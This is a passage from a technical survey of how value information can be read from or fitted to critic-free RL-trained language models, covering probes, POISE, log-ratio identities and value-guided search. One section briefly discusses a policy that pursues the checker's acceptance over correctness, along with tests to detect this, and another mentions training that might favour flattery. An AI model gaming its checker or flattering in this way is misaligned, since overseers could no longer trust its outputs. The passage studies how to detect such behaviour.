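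The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged only 0.28 over all layers. It fell to 0.15 when the test included changes as small as 0.1. The single-coordinate plots are therefore much cleaner than the typical result. Because the rescaling uses the whole answer, the reading for an early paragraph depends partly on what the model wrote later.

A more practical test used the probe to guide the model's writing. At the end of each paragraph, the model proposed four continuations, and the program kept the one the probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random and 67.3% when it used the model's own estimate of whether each candidate was correct. All four candidates continue the same text, so the gain can't come from the probe recognizing easy questions.

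Xu and colleagues also tested whether the value and dopamine coordinates belong to one system. When they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, the peaks and dips of coordinate 1517 moved, while zeroing a random 20% changed little. However, zeroing far fewer value neurons had already ruined the model's reasoning, so zeroing 20% could disturb many later signals.

### A linear probe that reads the model's answer

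Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, replaces GRPO's group mean during training with a linear probe's estimate of the prompt's value. For Qwen3-4B, the probe takes the layer 19 hidden states, averaged separately over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten tokens of the reasoning. It also receives three measures of entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

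The probe reads one answer but is trained to predict the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. It therefore learns to estimate how often the policy solves the problem, rather than whether that answer is correct. The answer can still help with this estimate, for example if each step seems uncertain.

Choi and colleagues compared this probe with a separate critic that started from the same model. They trained all of the critic's parameters, except for the 120-billion-parameter policy, where they trained a small adapter. Both the probe and the critic learned from 4,096 examples. The tests covered four policies and five datasets in math, coding, tool use and instruction following. They measured the value of each prompt as the policy's average score over eight fresh attempts. The probe had the smaller average error in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and its predictions had the higher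 correlation with measured value in 18. For Qwen3-4B on a set of math problems, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic.

The critic was at a disadvantage because it received only the prompt, while the probe also received a finished answer. An ablation on the same policy and dataset shows how much this difference matters.

| Input to the probe | Average error | Correlation |
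|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.251 | 0.49 |
| Hidden states of the prompt | 0.234 | 0.57 |
| Entropy | 0.152 | 0.78 |
| Hidden states of the reasoning | 0.132 | 0.82 |
| All except length | 0.124 | 0.83 |

When the probe saw only the prompt, its correlation was 0.57, below the critic's 0.68, although its average error was slightly smaller. The two experiments may have differed in small ways, since the full probe scored 0.87 in one and 0.83 in the other. Even so, much of the probe's advantage seems to come from reading an answer, and a critic might also have improved if it had seen one.

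Entropy alone, without hidden states, reached 0.78. The paper's probe worked almost equally well at every layer tested, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.83, but it also received the entropy measures in each test. It could therefore have done nearly as well even with hidden states from an uninformative layer.

### Using the other answer to keep the update unbiased

A probe that reads the answer being scored breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on that answer. If $g(\phi(y))$ is the probe's forecast after reading features $\phi$ of answer $y$, using it as the baseline adds an unwanted term to the average update:

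$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[g(\phi(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[g(\phi(y))\big]$$

This is the direction that raises the probe's average forecast. Because the baseline is subtracted, training would push the policy in the opposite direction, towards answers with low probe forecasts.

It would also weaken the training signal from the reward. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and the probe predicts 0.8 when it reads a right answer and 0.3 when it reads a wrong one. The advantages are then +0.2 and −0.3, a difference of 0.5. An unbiased baseline would keep the full difference of 1 between the rewards, so the average update is half as large as it should be. A probe that distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately would shrink the update further, and the policy would learn less.

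POISE avoids this by sampling two answers per prompt and exchanging their features:

$$b_1 = g(\phi(y_2)), \qquad b_2 = g(\phi(y_1))$$

As in RLOO, the two answers are independent, so the unwanted term is zero on average. The probe's training uses the same exchange, pairing each answer's features with the other's reward. The program calculates the baselines before updating the probe on the new batch, so that batch's rewards cannot leak into them.

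On seven math contests, the full method scored 50.1%, and PPO with a full-size critic scored 49.3%. A version that used only the prompt's hidden states, and needed just one answer per prompt, scored 47.5%. A version in which each answer supplied its own baseline scored 40.7%.

The main experiment trained two models on about 92,000 prompts from six domains, including math, code and logic. The table gives the average score on 17 benchmarks.

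| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 50.2% | 34.8% |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 57.2% | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

The comparison with RLOO is the most informative, because the two methods sample the same number of answers and differ only in the baseline. RLOO subtracts the other answer's reward, and POISE subtracts a forecast made from that answer. The forecast added 1.7 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The lead over PPO is less than a point, but POISE gets it without training a second large network. (As Choi and colleagues' analysis of gradient variance predicts, RLOO with two answers per prompt is already close to DAPO with eight.)

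The probe's accuracy stayed steady during training, but POISE refits it after every batch. A probe fitted only once could become outdated as the policy changes. POISE also gives one value per prompt, like the group mean, so it can't show where an answer went wrong. Choi and colleagues suggest forecasts for individual tokens as future work.

### Does the information come from a critic?

If a policy gets its value information from a critic, a model trained with PPO should contain value information that a model trained with GRPO lacks. Xu and colleagues located the value neurons in a GRPO-trained model (Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo), a PPO-trained model (Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero) and the base model Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured how much the three sets overlapped.

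*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GRPO, with no value model. The other name matches a model from RLHFlow, the group behind a release by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (February 2025). RLHFlow trained this model with PPO, according to the model card for its *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, which covers both models. The card doesn't mention a critic, but PPO normally has one. The card also lists the starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized relative of the Qwen-2.5-7B that Xu and colleagues name.

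The shares below show how much the two sets overlapped when each contained the top 1% of coordinates. They are converted from the paper's measure, which divides the number of coordinates in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Pair of models | Share of each set found in the other |
|---|---|
| Base model and SimpleRL-Zoo (GRPO) | 44% |
| Base model and PPO-Zero (PPO) | 45% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 38% |
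| Two random sets | 1% |

The model trained without a critic shares about as much with the base model as the PPO-trained model does. This suggests that both inherited the coordinates from pretraining, without needing a critic to create them. It also fits the usual PPO setup, in which a separate critic affects the policy only through the advantages, and no training step pushes the critic's forecasts into the policy's hidden states. A critic that shares its network with the policy could affect those states more directly.

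However, the overlap measures which coordinates the models share, not how well those coordinates predict success. Two models from the same family may also have their largest values in the same coordinates, which would produce an overlap even if those coordinates were unrelated to success. A more direct test would compare how accurately probes predict success in the base model and in each trained model.

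### Difficulty, a forecast, or something the model acts on

A probe may succeed because the hidden states represent how difficult the problem is, which would be much the same for any model. It may instead succeed because they contain a forecast of this particular model's success. That forecast may also affect what the model does next, such as whether it checks its work. Three tests can help distinguish these possibilities.

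| Test | Only difficulty | A forecast of its own success | A forecast the model acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the same outcomes from another model's hidden states | works equally well | works less well | works less well |
| Rank different continuations of one prompt | no better than guessing | better than guessing | better than guessing |
| Raise or lower the forecast inside the model | no particular effect | no particular effect | the model checks, continues or stops accordingly |

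The base model is a natural choice for the test with another model. A researcher would train a probe on its hidden states to predict the trained model's results on the same prompts. If this probe is as accurate as one that uses the trained model's hidden states, difficulty is enough to explain the accuracy of both. Problems that only one of the two models solves are the most useful, because difficulty alone can't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues compared the location of value neurons in the base model but did not run this test, and neither did Choi and colleagues.

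Two results are good reason to take the difficulty explanation seriously. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, question length predicted success nearly as well as the value neurons did. The $V_0$ model also predicted success well without access to the policy's hidden states.

Ranking continuations of the same problem rules out difficulty as the explanation, because difficulty is the same for all of them. The guided search with dopamine coordinates is the best evidence of this kind, and it suggests that the hidden states contain more than difficulty. But a probe could also pick good paragraphs by detecting errors, without forecasting anything. A researcher could distinguish error detection from forecasting by using prefixes with an error that the policy usually corrects. In the 17 × 6 example, if the policy corrects four errors in five, the value after a wrong number is still 0.80. An accurate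 forecast would therefore fall only slightly, while an error detector's output would change sharply.

Zeroing coordinates is a poor test of whether the model acts on a forecast, because it can disrupt everything else those coordinates do. A better test would change the forecast slightly while the model is partway through an answer. If the model uses its forecast, lowering it after a correct step should make the model recheck that step or try another method, and raising it after an error should make the model carry on. The model should otherwise remain as capable as before. Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of targeted steering as a next step.

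### Expected correctness is not a goal

Even if all of these tests succeeded and a probe accurately forecast the model's own success, this would not show that the model is trying to be right. A student can know that they will probably fail an exam without caring about it. The researcher chose success as the probe's label and could have chosen another, such as whether the answer will exceed 1,000 tokens or contain a table. Hidden states may predict these equally well, but that would not show that the model aims to write tables.

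Such a probe also could not separate the two arithmetic policies from earlier, one aiming for the right product and the other for the checker's acceptance, as long as the checker makes no errors. To separate them, a researcher needs problems on which the checker is predictably wrong, and two probes, one to forecast whether an answer is right and one to forecast whether it will be accepted. The researcher can then alter each forecast and see whether the policy's choices change. If the policy drops a right answer when the researcher lowers the forecast of acceptance, but its choices stay the same when the forecast of correctness changes, that would be evidence that it pursues acceptance.

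The evidence so far is also limited to tasks with checkable answers. Xu and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, and Choi and colleagues leave rewards from rubrics and judge models for later work. These are the settings where what gets approved is most likely to differ from what is true.

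## Can value be read from the model's own token probabilities?

A researcher can compare each token's probability before and after reinforcement learning instead of fitting a probe to hidden states. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that a language model is "secretly a Q-function", where Q is the expected return after a particular next token. Under certain conditions, the change in a token's probability gives its advantage exactly, but typical GRPO runs don't meet most of these conditions.

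### Where the identity comes from

Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be what the optimal policy can expect after writing token $a$ in state $s$, counting later rewards and subtracting later penalties. The best next-token probabilities maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big]$$

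To find them, define

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the quantity to maximize becomes

$$\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and the value it achieves is $V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$. Taking the logarithm of the definition of $\pi^*$ gives the identity:

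$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The left side is the log-ratio times the penalty coefficient, and the right side is the token's advantage. Rafailov and colleagues include the reference model's log-probability in Q, so they can equate Q with the logits, the scores that the final layer converts into probabilities.

Before the final reward arrives, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is just $V^*(s_{t+1})$. When we add up the identity over a whole answer, the intermediate values therefore cancel. With $\ell_t$ as the log-ratio of token $t$, this leaves

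$$R - V^*(s_0) = \beta\,(\ell_0 + \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_T)$$

The sum over the first part of an answer gives the change in value since the prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, uses the same formula. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the unknown $V^*(s_0)$ cancels when they are compared.

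### Differences between tokens, but not the level of value

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a state has only two possible next tokens, A and B. Training raises the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.6, so B falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If the policy is now optimal, A has an advantage of 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.069, and B has an advantage of 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.056. A is therefore worth 0.125 more than B. But the probabilities would be the same whether A was worth 0.925 and B 0.800, or A 0.225 and B 0.100.

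These two advantages average 0.019 under the policy, whereas an accurate critic's would average zero. They differ because $V^*$ subtracts the penalty for the current token. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes this average, which equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence at that state. It also sets the missing level by using the mean reward of a group of answers as the prompt's value.

The value in the identity is also not the success rate that a checker-trained critic forecasts. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that it is an exponential average over the reference model's continuations. With right-or-wrong rewards, and $v$ as the reference model's success rate from a state, this becomes

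$$V^*(s) = \beta \log\big(1 - v + v\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

This is close to the average reward when $\beta$ is large and close to the best achievable reward when $\beta$ is small. In the 17 × 6 example, suppose the original policy is the reference model. Its success rate is 0.60 after "60 +", 0.90 after "42", and 0 after a wrong number.

| Measure | Value after "60 +" | Value after "42" | Advantage of "42" | Advantage of a wrong number |
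|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the reference | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| $V^*$ with β = 10 | 0.61 | 0.90 | +0.29 | −0.61 |
| $V^*$ with β = 1 | 0.71 | 0.93 | +0.23 | −0.71 |
| $V^*$ with β = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 | −0.95 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the decisive token "42" has an advantage of only 0.04, because the optimal policy almost never makes the mistake.

### Does a GRPO run meet the conditions?

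The identity requires a reference penalty, and many reasoning runs have none. Kang and colleagues switched the penalty off in their GRPO baseline, following common practice. With $\beta = 0$, the left side of the identity is zero however much a token's probability has changed, so there is no way to convert the change into units of reward.

Where there is a penalty, training must also come close to its optimum. For right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the optimal policy would solve it 99.96% of the time. If the trained policy solves it only half the time, training has multiplied the odds by 9, which would be optimal for $\beta = 0.46$. Using the run's setting of 0.1 would understate the difference in reward between right and wrong answers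 by a factor of almost five, and the correction needed would probably differ for another problem.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a similar distortion, because dividing the reward by $\sigma$ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient by $\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling a token's probability would correspond to an advantage of 0.035 in a group where half the answers are right, but only 0.023 in a group where one in eight is. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that the policies at which GRPO training would settle don't have the exponential form of $\pi^*$, so adjusting $\beta$ wouldn't fully restore the identity. Clipping is less of a problem in principle, since it limits the size of each update but not where training settles.

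The researcher also needs the exact reference model. This is easy to obtain if a team trained from a public model and kept it as the reference throughout, but some methods replace the reference during training. In *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) designed a critic-free method around the identity and proved that its objective recovers values up to a constant. Their reference is the policy from the previous iteration, so the theorem does not apply directly to a comparison between the final policy and the original model.

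The formula still produces numbers if a run doesn't meet these conditions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is optimal for some reward function that can reward individual tokens. For example, if right answers in the training batches happened to begin with "Okay" more often than wrong ones, the policy might learn to write "Okay". The implied reward would include a bonus for that word, even though the checker never gave one.

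### Evidence that log-ratios contain useful information

Rafailov and colleagues tested their idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one summary, they changed a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios changed little except at the altered words. This is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

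Rafailov and colleagues also tested the identity through search. If the log-ratios are advantages, searching for a likely answer under the trained policy also searches for a high-value one. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they interpret as over-optimizing an imperfect reward.

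Yuan, Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model, whose output is a log-ratio, on about 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. They used the log-ratio of each step to choose among complete solutions by other models. This worked better than their version of Math-Shepherd, which learns from step labels made by sampling continuations. Collecting those labels and training on them took 38.8 times as much computation, and adding them to the log-ratio model's training data didn't improve it further. But choosing the right solution doesn't require accurate values at every step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the sum over a whole answer, but users then score prefixes.

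Other methods use such models during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME updates a separate log-ratio model on each batch's right-or-wrong labels and combines its token rewards with the final reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents. In both methods, the log-ratios come from an extra network, as a critic's forecasts would, so neither method shows that the policy's own probabilities contain the same information.

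VIMPO uses the policy's own probabilities. Its loss pushes each answer's summed log-ratio, after subtracting the KL terms, towards the answer's reward minus the group mean. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 39.5% on four math benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. When Kang and colleagues randomly flipped a quarter of the training rewards, VIMPO averaged 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO averaged 32.2%. Each result comes from a single run.

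These scores don't show that VIMPO's implied values are accurate. Kang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0005. If half of a group's answers are right, each right answer has a centered reward of 0.5, so for the identity to hold, its log-ratios would have to add up to at least 0.5/0.0005 = 1,000. The policy would have to make that answer at least $e^{1000}$ times as probable as the reference model does, which is far beyond what training could plausibly do. The loss can still push probabilities in a useful direction when the identity is not close to holding.

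For GRPO itself, the most direct evidence comes from *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026). It defines a token's value by comparing the expected reward after that token with the expected reward after the alternatives. Repeated GRPO updates on one fixed batch steadily widened the average gap in value between tokens whose probability rose and those whose probability fell. Changes in probability therefore contain some information about the value of individual tokens, even though GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. An average gap doesn't show how reliable the change is for any single token.

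### The claim about supervised training

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models trained only to imitate example answers. They treat imitation as a search for a reward function under which the examples would be optimal. From this they derive that each logit equals Q plus an unknown number $C(s)$, which is the same for every token in a state but can differ between states.

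To compare states, they use the log-sum-exp of the logits as the value, which requires assuming that $C(s)$ usually varies less than the value does. This is hard to justify because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training on token probabilities does not directly determine $C(s)$.

As evidence, they compared six models. Four were copies of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different quarter of a chat dataset, and two were existing chat models. Each model ranked the steps of solutions to the MATH-500 problems by this measure. The rankings were positively correlated for every pair of models, and almost identical for the four copies.

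But the models' numbers can agree without measuring value. The four copies started from the same pretrained model and may have kept its logit offsets, and the numbers from all six models might reflect something as simple as the type of token that ends a step. Wang, Cheng and colleagues call their evidence indirect. Sampling continuations from the same steps would show whether a higher number means a higher chance of success.

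### Why log-ratios can depend too much on wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratio reward models with ordinary ones, which apply a linear layer to the hidden state at the end of the answer. They used the same starting models, data and loss for both.

Razin and colleagues proved that log-ratio models can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, which rules out one possible explanation for these models' weakness. They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. A log-ratio model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, yet it never generated a valid route. Raising a valid route's probability from one in a trillion to one in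 a billion is enough to give it a high log-ratio, but the model will still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the log-ratio model's dependence on particular tokens. When training raises an ordinary model's score for one answer, the scores of answers with similar hidden states tend to rise too, even if their wording differs. Training a log-ratio model raises the probability of specific tokens, which can lower the probability of other tokens that express the same thing.

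They showed this by training both kinds of model to prefer four phrases that express agreement over four that express disagreement. Both were always right on the original phrases. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were still always right, but the log-ratio models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of answer pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly. For the chat-trained models, "reworded" answers are mostly paraphrases and translations, while for the math-trained models they are a different set of math answers.

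| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Log-ratio models did better, however, when the chat-trained models judged math and code. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that found a similar weakness in token-level log-ratio rewards, which can fit the training data well but often generalize poorly.

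Razin and colleagues tested dedicated reward models on complete answers, so their percentages don't carry over to GRPO policies. But if a GRPO policy's log-ratios also depend on wording, a researcher who inserts a flattering sentence into an answer and sees a high log-ratio would not know whether training had favored flattery or just those words. Testing several paraphrases would help distinguish the two.

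### A value signal in the backward pass

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that critic-free training works well partly because the backward pass, which computes how to change the model's parameters, contains an estimate of the value gradient. The value gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a hidden state would raise the expected reward fastest.

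The argument starts with an idealized model in which every state and the final reward are smooth functions of the previous states, apart from random noise that does not depend on the parameters. One can then trace the effect of a state on the return $G_t$ backward through the whole answer:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\partial G_t}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\lambda_t \mid s_t = s] = \frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s}$$

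The signal $\lambda_t$, called a costate, equals the value gradient on average. The connection to PPO and GRPO also assumes that the policy adds noise to a continuous action, clipping is inactive, and the advantages are fixed numbers.

Real language models choose discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through that choice. Asadulaev and colleagues reply that attention provides another path, because later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones directly. Their bound on the missing part of each step is proportional to $\sqrt{H_t/\log |\mathcal{V}|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next token and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The bound is small when the next token is nearly certain. It is more than three times as large for a two-to-one choice, such as between "42" and a wrong number, as for a 99-to-1 choice. The approximation may therefore be worst at the tokens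 where the model could still go wrong.

Asadulaev and colleagues tested the theory on 20 pretraining checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, using a task in which the model copies a label (A, B, C or D) from its prompt. The reward was the probability of the correct label, which made it smooth enough to measure the gradients exactly. A score combining the strength of the signal with the room left for improvement had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with how much each checkpoint gained from GRPO. They describe the set-up as partly toy-like. Since the answer is a single label, the experiment also can't show whether the signal identifies the decisive step in a long answer.

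Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not provide a value readout for a finished policy. The backward pass requires rewards for sampled answers, and it produces a direction for each hidden state rather than an expected reward.

### Using log-ratios to inspect a GRPO model

A researcher who has the policy, its reference model and the checker can test whether the identity holds. With right-or-wrong rewards, the summed log-ratio should be the same for all right answers to a prompt, and the same for all wrong ones. The two values should differ by $1/\beta$, or 10 for $\beta = 0.1$. If the sums vary widely among right answers, either training has shifted probability among them in ways the reward doesn't explain, or it stopped well short of the optimum.

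Most GRPO models will probably fail this test. If they do, their log-ratios show what training changed but have no reliable scale. Suppose training raises the probability of "42" after "60 +" from 0.67 to 0.80 and then, with more training, to 0.90. The log-ratio grows from 0.18 to 0.30 even if "42" leads to a right answer just as often as before. The positive sign shows that training favored "42" over the alternatives, but the size depends partly on how long training lasted.

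Log-ratios are therefore most useful for finding tokens to examine. Computing them takes one pass of each model over an existing answer, so a researcher can scan thousands of answers for tokens with large changes, then estimate value by sampling continuations only at those tokens.

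## How is a value model fitted to a finished policy, and what does it add to search?

Sampling continuations gives an accurate value for one prefix at a time. To get values for millions of prefixes, a researcher can instead train a separate network, called a value model, after the policy's training has ended. It has the same kind of output as a PPO critic, but its target is fixed because the policy no longer changes. The method needs only the policy, a set of prompts and a checker, so it also works for models trained with GRPO.

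### The fitting procedure

1. Freeze the policy, its sampling temperature and its token limit, since changing any of these changes the values.
2. Sample several answers to each of many prompts.
3. Score every finished answer with the checker.
4. Cut the answers into prefixes, either at every token or at a few random points.
5. Label each prefix with the final score of its answer, or with the average score of several new continuations.
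6. Train a network to predict the label from the text of the prefix.
7. Test the network on new prompts by comparing its forecasts with the success rates of many continuations.

The test must use new prompts, not just new answers to the training prompts. Otherwise a network could do well by memorizing how often the policy solved each training prompt.

### Why final outcomes are enough

Labeling a prefix with the outcome of a single answer looks crude, because a prefix with a value of 0.9 still gets the label 0 one time in ten. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove that regression averages out this noise. Suppose $n$ of the sampled answers begin with a certain prefix, and $k$ of them turn out right. If the network's forecast for this prefix is $v$, the prefix contributes

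$$k(1-v)^2 + (n-k)v^2$$

to the squared error. The derivative with respect to $v$ is $2(nv - k)$, which is zero at $v = k/n$. The best forecast is therefore the share of right answers, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value. In the 17 × 6 example, about 600 of every 1,000 answers that begin "60 +" are right, so the best forecast is about 0.60. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same minimum.

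The proof treats each prefix separately, but a prefix of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice in the data. With $n = 1$, the forecast that minimizes the loss is the observed outcome, 0 or 1, so a network that reached this minimum would have memorized the outcomes. Networks can estimate value because they give similar forecasts to similar prefixes, which averages over their outcomes. This averaging also causes errors when prefixes that look alike have very different values.

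Yu and colleagues contrast outcome labels with process labels, which mark whether each step so far is correct. A correct step can still lead to a dead end, and only outcome labels reflect that. On Game of 24, a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, search with their value model solved 78.7% of the problems, compared with 11.7% for a majority vote over 100 answers from the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

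### What repeated continuations cost

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 prefixes by sampling 64 continuations of 4,000 tokens from each. This takes 1,000 × 64 × 4,000 = 256 million tokens, and the standard error of each label is at most $\sqrt{0.25/64} = 0.0625$. The same number of tokens would produce 64,000 complete answers of that length, and the outcome of each answer labels all of its prefixes. These labels are much noisier, but they cover far more text, and the network can average out the noise.

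The repeated continuations are worth the computation in testing, because a researcher can use them to check whether the forecast for a particular prefix was right. Even a perfect value model would have an average squared error of up to 0.004 against 64-sample measurements. This error is highest for prefixes with values near one half, so a researcher should not expect a lower figure on those prefixes.

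### How Value-Guided Search works

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to long reasoning in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They started with 94,000 math problems, removed those without a checkable answer, and later dropped the roughly 10% that the policy never solved, which left 45,000.

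For each problem, they sampled 14 answers from four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each answer at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter policy finish it. This gave 56 labeled continuations per problem, about 2.5 million in total, with over 30 billion tokens. The labels describe the small policy's chances, even when a larger model wrote the prefix. Using several models adds prefixes that the small policy would rarely write itself, which is useful because search can reach them.

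The value model also has 1.5 billion parameters. At every token of a continuation, it assigns probabilities to three outcomes: a right answer, a wrong answer, and running out of tokens. The value is the probability of a right answer.

The search works in blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of $N$ answers, the program keeps $N/2$ partial answers, samples two continuations of each, and keeps the half with the highest values. At larger budgets it splits the work among several independent searches, which makes the answers more varied. When all the answers are finished, the program chooses the result by a vote in which each answer is weighted by its final value.

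The table gives the average accuracy on four high-school competitions with 30 problems each. Methods in the same row generate about the same number of tokens, and running the value model adds less than 1% to the computation.

| Policy | Budget in answers | Majority vote | Vote weighted by value | Search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
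| 7 billion parameters | 128 | 50.5% | | 56.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 64 | 59.6% | | 61.0% |

For the smallest policy, 3.5 of the 6 points come from weighting the votes, which only requires judging finished answers. Search adds the other 2.5 points, or three of the 120 problems. A separate experiment gives better evidence that forecasts made partway through an answer help. When Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random but kept the weighted vote, accuracy was lower at every budget. The value model's ability to recognize easy problems can't explain the difference, because the candidates were attempts at the same problem.

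The value model may have helped partly by predicting which answers would finish within the token limit. Up to half of the small policy's ordinary answers hit the limit of 16,384 tokens, and search shortened the average answer from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. A network that detected rambling text would improve accuracy here even if it could not find mathematical errors. In one published example, a block with a serious algebra mistake that the answer never recovered from got a value of 0.337, higher than blocks with more obvious faults.

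The best block size was also large, at 4,096 tokens, which allows at most four choices per answer. Accuracy fell when the program chose between shorter blocks, although it could then choose more often. The result shows that the model can compare long stretches of reasoning, but it provides little evidence about the model's forecasts for single steps.

### Search for code and for agents

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) fitted value models to policies that write code. Each prefix ends at a line break, and the reward is the share of tests that the finished program passes. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean that half of the continuations pass every test and the rest pass none, or that every continuation passes half the tests. The labels come from Monte Carlo tree search with the frozen policy. The search visits promising branches more often, so its averages may be somewhat higher than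 the value under ordinary sampling.

The method was tested on 500 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges, with two versions of Qwen3-8B. One was trained with ordinary GRPO and the other with ReST-GRPO, which also starts some answers from prefixes of successful programs. A separate value model was fitted to each policy's output.

| Policy | Alone | With value model and search |
|---|---|---|
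| GRPO | 40.3% | 53.8% |
| ReST-GRPO | 56.5% | 64.2% |

Comparing search with the policy alone favors search, because search takes much more computation than writing one program. Zhoubian and colleagues therefore also sampled 260 complete programs from the ReST-GRPO policy and used the value model to choose the best, which took about as long as the search. This scored 61.9%. Choosing among finished programs accounts for 5.4 points of the improvement, and using the value model's forecasts during the search adds 2.3. The proportions are similar for math.

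*KARL* (2026) extends the approach to an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The policy is trained without a critic, and a 4-billion-parameter value model is then fitted to its attempts. At every step, the policy proposes two actions and the program takes the one with the higher forecast from the value model. With 17 such searches and a weighted vote, accuracy on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark rose from 59.6% to 70.4%.

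Without a value model, a related KARL policy made 20 ordinary attempts, combined their answers itself, and scored 69.5%. That is about two of the 230 questions fewer than value-guided search, which used 17 searches with two candidates per step and so generated roughly as many steps as 34 attempts. Weighting the votes by value did beat an ordinary majority vote over the same searches, so the value model's scores contained useful information.

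*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that value is the optimal score for a prefix if the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion. But if the search collects answers for a vote, the usefulness of another continuation depends on the answers already collected. A learned value estimate also cannot guarantee that a discarded prefix was hopeless, whereas a valid proof of a contradiction could.

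### Search during training

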